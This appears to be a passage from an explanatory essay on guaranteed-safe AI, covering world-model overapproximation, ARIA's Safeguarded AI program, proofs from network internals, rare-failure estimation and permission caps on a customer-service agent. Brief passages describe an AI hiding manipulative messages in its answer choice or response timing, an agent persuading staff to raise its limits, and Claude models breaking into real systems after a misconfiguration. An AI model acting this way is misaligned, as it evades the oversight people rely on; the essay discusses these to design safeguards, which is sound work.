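In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. Ammann agrees that the method has limited scope. She thinks it suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

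#### The festival, a virus and a hidden message

The festival case requires both a looser model and a better specification. Writing a model in which any group of robots can lose their connections together is easy, and takes less work than estimating how often this happens. A verifier could then find that forty robots can stop at once and block a lane, but this doesn't violate a specification that only forbids hitting people. Somebody still has to think of requiring a clear lane, because loosening the world model doesn't add requirements to the specification.

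Ammann's example from biology has a similar limit. She suggests guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people by checking every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The check wouldn't require predicting how ill a patient would become. It would be conservative enough to reject some helpful gene therapies, and it would cover viruses nobody has imagined. But it wouldn't cover DNA that does harm in some other way, such as a gene for a toxin that acts outside cells.

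Overapproximation can even be applied to human psychology, which nobody knows how to model. A powerful AI might hide a manipulative message in its choice among several correct answers. If 1,024 answers would pass the verifier, that choice can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ammann therefore suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This limits manipulation without any theory of what persuades people. But the AI could also send information by answering some questions faster than others, as a commenter on Ammann's reply pointed out, and the one-bit limit doesn't cover timing.

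#### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per time step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and 20 steps per second, this is about 99.9 percent for a minute but only 93 percent for an hour. These figures also depend on someone's estimate of ε.

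Guarantees over short periods may be enough in some cases. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that, after the next couple of steps, a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. In the warehouse, the verifier might confirm every minute that switching off the chargers would keep the batteries below 60 °C. This works only if the backup action is safe, and stopping wasn't safe at the festival.

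### Does known physics complete the list?

Even an unforeseen mechanism has to obey the laws of physics. Steve Omohundro, who cowrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied to Dickson that we already have a complete formal understanding of the laws that matter. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. These theories might fail near black holes or at energies above about 10¹¹ electron volts, but chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts.

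Physical laws can provide bounds without any simulation. Suppose the company keeps each spare battery in a steel locker that weighs 100 kilograms, and the contents of a locker can release at most 5 million joules of heat. It takes about 500 joules to warm a kilogram of steel by one degree, so the steel's average temperature can rise by at most

5,000,000 / (100 × 500) = 100 °C

This holds for dents, manufacturing faults and chemical reactions that nobody has described, because all of them conserve energy. (It doesn't rule out a hot spot that burns through the steel, or poisonous smoke.)

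More detailed questions soon require too much computation. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that computation is a main challenge and suggest building models in layers, as physicists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Someone would then have to prove that each layer is a sound simplification of the one below.

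Physics also doesn't determine what is in the locker. If somebody stores a can of paint thinner next to the battery, the limit of 5 million joules is wrong even though energy is still conserved. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Ammann answers that a model doesn't need complete data on initial conditions, because limits on them are often enough. But a model that allowed every initial condition consistent with physics would have to account for possible paint thinner in every locker and a possible festival on every street. Engineers have to exclude some of these possibilities to prove anything, and one that they exclude may happen.

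Finally, the equations of physics contain no term for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse than some default.
2. A different event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the robots stop in the lane and delay an ambulance, and the patient's outcome scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the default is 0.8. If the patient would have scored 0.8 had the robots pulled onto the sidewalk, stopping in the lane caused harm. The definition of harm gives the right answer here, but only because somebody put the patient in the model and chose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point".

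### The Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

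The program has changed course twice. In November 2025, it dropped a plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for building models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the program's mathematical tools.

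ARIA later canceled the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. Projects from the first phase, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. ARIA gives two reasons on the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. First, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, when it seemed possible that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. Rapid progress had since proved that hypothesis false. Second, ARIA considered the need for reliable tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

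Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new program thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. These reasons, the pace of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, don't imply that sound world models are impossible. The program still plans to develop models that combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, and it hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as its tools mature.

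The thesis comes close to Hatfield-Dodds's view of where the difficulty moves. Ammann writes that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit carefully. She sees this as a reason to build tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a working demonstration, and one may come from cybersecurity sooner than from a warehouse. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall. A firewall suits a loose model because everything that reaches it over the network is a string of bits. Engineers can include every possible string in the model and still prove which ones the firewall blocks, but they have no comparable description of everything that could happen to a warehouse.

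## Do learned policies in open-ended domains have structure that a guarantee can rest on?

A firewall and a language model agent both handle strings of bits, but the agent's strings matter because of what people and programs do with them. Suppose the robot company puts such an agent in charge of customer service, where it reads emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and reroutes robots. Training produced the agent's policy by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody wrote it by hand. The engineers want a guarantee about this agent that is as firm as their knowledge of how hard a dropped bag can hit the ground.

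### What a law of physics rules out

Suppose a bag slides off the robot's lid from a height of 1 meter. Its energy of motion when it lands can't exceed the energy it had from its height, so

½mv² ≤ mgh, and therefore v ≤ √(2 × 9.81 × 1) ≈ 4.4 meters per second

The mass m cancels, so the limit is the same whether the bag holds flour or cutlery, and air resistance only slows the bag down. Without dropping anything, the engineers have ruled out a landing at 10 meters per second. The limit holds only if nobody throws the bag and nothing inside propels it.

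Limited speeds and local interaction let engineers ignore most of the world. If nothing on the sidewalk moves faster than 10 meters per second, anything that hits a parked robot in the next half second must already be within 5 meters. Continuity also helps with monitoring. If a robot can gain at most 1 meter per second of speed each second, it can gain at most 0.1 meters per second between readings taken a tenth of a second apart, so a sensor will catch it speeding up.

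It is hard to find anything similar for the customer service agent. "Refund $20" and "Refund $2000" differ by two characters. Copying the customer database leaves the original intact, so there is no conserved quantity whose loss somebody might notice. One message can reach 100,000 customers within seconds, and if the agent keeps notes, an instruction hidden in an email from March can affect a decision in June. Physics limits how many words the agent's computer can produce per second, but a single "yes" may approve a payment.

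### Structure built into a network

Designers can build some structure, such as symmetry, into a network before training. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so chemists use networks whose energy prediction can't change when the molecule rotates. This guarantee covers orientations that never appeared in the training data, and such networks typically need fewer examples.

Language has a few exact symmetries too. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't affect the answer. If a program runs a model on all 24 orders of four options and averages the probabilities for each option, the order can't affect the result, though the answer can still be wrong. Rewording is harder because, while there is a formula for rotating a molecule by 30 degrees, there is none that produces every sentence with the same meaning as "Where is my order?"

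In physics-informed training, developers penalize a network when its predictions violate a known equation. For the falling bag, the penalty could grow with the gap between the predicted acceleration and 9.81 m/s². This can improve predictions where there are no measurements, as long as the equation applies there. It guarantees nothing, because training reduces violations only at the points where the developers calculated them. In a stricter design, the network learns a formula for energy, and developers calculate the motion from that formula. This keeps the learned energy constant apart from numerical error. In simulations of pendulums and orbiting bodies, these networks keep the energy nearly steady over long runs, while it drifts in ordinary networks. Nobody has an equation for customer service that developers could use in the penalty.

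The third option is to bound a network's sensitivity, so that a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output. The margin check works this way for images and control systems. For text, someone first has to define a small change. "Do it now" and "do it not" differ by only one character, while two polite versions of the same complaint may share hardly any words. Developers can instead measure distances between the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, but those distances depend on the model.

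*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that replacing a single word with a dictionary synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases. GPT-2 is small and old, and some of those changes may have been reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. To verify anything about rewording, the researchers drew a region around the numerical representations of each word's listed synonyms. Such a region includes points that correspond to no word and leaves out any rewording that changes the structure of the sentence.

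*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a global bound on sensitivity is unsuitable for language models. In experiments, training with such bounds has reduced accuracy and certified robustness only to tiny changes in the input. The bounds make it harder for attention to pick out the words that matter, and a useful agent has to react strongly to the word "not". Checking every text individually isn't feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of length 10. Verification is practical only when the inputs follow a pattern that someone can describe compactly, as order numbers do but customers' emails don't.

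### Proofs from a network's own workings

Training may also create structure that nobody designed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find it by working out what algorithm a trained network carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such findings into proofs.

Each of 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, was trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had a single layer each and were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. They all used roughly the same method: a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number it attends to most.

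Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its accuracy. Gross and colleagues used the architecture to shorten the proof. They showed that if such a network answers correctly on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the more varied inputs made from them. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

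| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder error bound for one part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computing than the first and still covers every input. But it allows an error rate of up to 4.7 percent when the true rate is 0.08 percent, so its bound is about sixty times too high. A proof this loose can't support a claim about one-in-a-billion failures. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds were tighter when the approximation was more faithful to the network, which suggests that understanding the network better would help tighten them.

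The main obstacle is that small errors compound. Suppose a network has ten layers, an approximation adds an error of up to 0.1 at each layer, and each layer can double the error it receives. The worst case after ten layers is

0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 102

even if the real errors mostly cancel and the total stays near 0.1. A proof may not assume that they cancel unless somebody can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do.

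*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a network that describes activity across many layers of the model being studied with a shared list of features. In principle, a program could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The researchers tried this mainly on a model with 33 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were meaningful for single layers of one type but vacuous for the whole model.

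Features can also mislead the people who rely on them. In one example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the most active features for a request concerned growing a pathogen, so an auditor relying on them would have blocked the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features concerned workplace culture. The researchers retrained one set of features to match GPT-2 more closely, which cut the proved error bound by about 90 percent. Even then, of the twenty most active features, they could prove that two or three at most would survive when words were replaced with synonyms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that several mechanistic descriptions may fit the same behavior, and that researchers haven't settled how much confidence each deserves.

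Complete understanding is still limited to tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One network with 10 parameters finds the second-largest of two numbers. The center's researchers calculated from its parameters that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to its measured error rate. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters without success, and GPT-2 has almost 300,000 times as many.

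### Estimates of outputs that nobody has seen

Even without a proof, one can use a network's internal workings to estimate how often it will fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as "He screamed:" followed by random capitals, and estimated how often a particular word or fragment would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which they measured by running each model about 4 billion times on each kind of text. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one example.

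One approach used importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the rare output. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such input. Its better version splits the model's final internal activity on each run into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so a thousand runs yield a million combinations. If 5 of those would produce the rare output, the estimate is 5 in a million. The assumption of independence is a structural prior, and the estimate will be wrong if large values of one part tend to occur with small values of the other.

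Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But a search can't work in some cases. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input with a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs. A dangerous behavior with a well-hidden trigger would be a similar case, which is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in the less accurate approach.

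Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the 2024 comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They propose a fairer score and a new method that approaches the rare output in stages. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the output and makes variations of them. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The new method did better than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The models were no larger than those in the 2024 comparison.

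In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, reorganized its research around the concrete goal of predicting networks' behavior more accurately than random sampling can (*Competing with sampling*). Wu (a different Wu), Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for one type of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, spreads and correlations of each layer's activity from those of the layer before, without ever running the network.

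On networks with four layers of 256 units, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, using about as much computing as 5,700 sample runs. With that much computing, sampling would nearly always have returned zero. The method's advantage over sampling shrank with depth, from a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. At eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

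These networks were untrained, with random weights and random inputs, and the method relies on that randomness. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that patterns the method ignores can become much more important in a trained network. The center hopes to track these patterns as they form during training. It could then train a model to lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe that had never occurred in any test. This is still a plan, even for small trained networks.

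### Limits on what an agent can do

The robot company can limit the damage its agent does without understanding the agent. Suppose the payment system rejects any refund that is above $50 or would push the day's total past $1,000. The agent then can't lose more than $1,000 a day through refunds, whatever it writes and whatever emails it receives. This limit works much like a conservation law, except that programmers have to enforce it. The doubt moves from the agent's billions of parameters to a short piece of ordinary code, which engineers can test thoroughly or even verify.

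Such a limit also makes it possible to use a clean record to bound the expected loss, which requires a cap on losses. After 300 days without a wrongful refund, the rule of three puts the expected loss below $10 a day with 95 percent confidence. If conditions change, the expected loss may exceed $10 a day, but the limit still keeps losses to $1,000 a day.

Other limits work the same way. An agent without access to customers' addresses can't reveal them, unless a customer has put one in an email. If an agent's login expires every hour, a process that goes wrong will stop within an hour, unless the agent has already scheduled something for later.

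A limit prevents harm only if it holds. If the programmers applied the daily cap separately to each of the company's forty agents, the company can lose $40,000 a day. The agent may also persuade an employee to raise the limit. A misconfiguration can remove a limit, as it did for the Claude models that broke into real systems.

Blocking an action also prevents a harm only if the harm depends on that action. An agent that can't issue large refunds might still give away $500 vouchers through the marketing system. It might also tell a customer with a nut allergy that a cake is safe to eat. Limiting its permissions doesn't prevent that, because answering questions is the agent's job. The company could block all questions about food, but each restriction of this kind makes the agent less useful.

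Limits can also cause harm. If the agent may send only five robot commands per minute, it can't do much damage to the fleet. But on the evening of the festival it would need eight minutes to move forty robots out of the way.

### Scaling laws and other regularities

Some patterns also seem to hold across many models. The best known are scaling laws, curves that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. They have been useful for planning, and they helped motivate the choice of curve for forecasting rare answers from language models.

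*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that when models were asked for random choices, such as a lucky number, their answers on average concentrated on fewer and fewer options as training progressed. The paper likens this to crystallization. The researchers used 15 tasks, with 100 different openings each, to compare four training stages in two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

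Water crystallizes because of forces between its molecules, and those forces are the same in every glass. Nobody has identified a comparable reason why a third family of models, or a new training method, would have to follow the pattern. The Titius–Bode rule, a simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun, is a similar case. It fitted Uranus well when William Herschel discovered that planet in 1781, but it puts the next planet at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and Neptune is at about 30. Astronomers found Neptune by applying Newton's law of gravity to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

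Newton's law of gravity differs from a scaling law only in degree. Both are regularities, and Newton's turned out to be slightly wrong about Mercury. But Newton's law had passed tests on apples, tides and comets, and an exception would have upset predictions everywhere else, whereas a scaling law can fail for next year's model without anything else having to change.

A scaling law would also be little help in predicting catastrophes, even if it never failed, because it predicts an average. If a model gives one disastrous answer in a billion, the average will barely change unless that answer has an enormous effect on the measured error. The model could therefore follow the predicted curve while acquiring a new way to fail.

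### Will anyone find usable laws?

Paul Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center as its executive director in 2026, makes the hopeful case in *Returning to ARC* that when a calculation behaves surprisingly, mathematicians and physicists have almost always explained it eventually. He sees no reason why neural networks should be fundamentally different, although they are far more complicated. Nobody can yet predict, by analyzing how GPT-5.6 works, how often it will solve a certain type of math problem, so they have to run it and count.

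His case depends on two bets. The first is that every such behavior has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behavior by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

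The historical record may make the first bet look better than it is, since people tend to remember the puzzles that somebody solved. Even if an explanation exists, it could be impossible to recover from the finished network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't scramble networks deliberately, but the center takes the possibility seriously enough to want to watch the structure form during training. The post also says that the center's researchers don't yet fully understand any nontrivial example of using structure to improve estimates.

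Skeptics can grant all of this and still doubt that the laws would cover an open-ended domain. Estimating how often an agent fails requires a distribution of inputs. The center accepts that it will have to learn this distribution from samples, since analyzing a network won't reveal how often people ask for homework help. The post argues that sampling is safe here because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the data to do so. This seems too optimistic for an agent that reads email from strangers, some of whom will be trying to fool it. The estimate will also leave out festivals if the samples contain none.

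The estimate also requires a formal definition of a bad outcome, which the post calls the most neglected part of the center's research. For some outcomes, the definition would have to refer to things outside the network. With a complete explanation of the customer service agent, the company might learn how often the agent will call a cake nut-free. But whether the cake contains nuts depends on the bakery, which can change its recipe without telling anyone.
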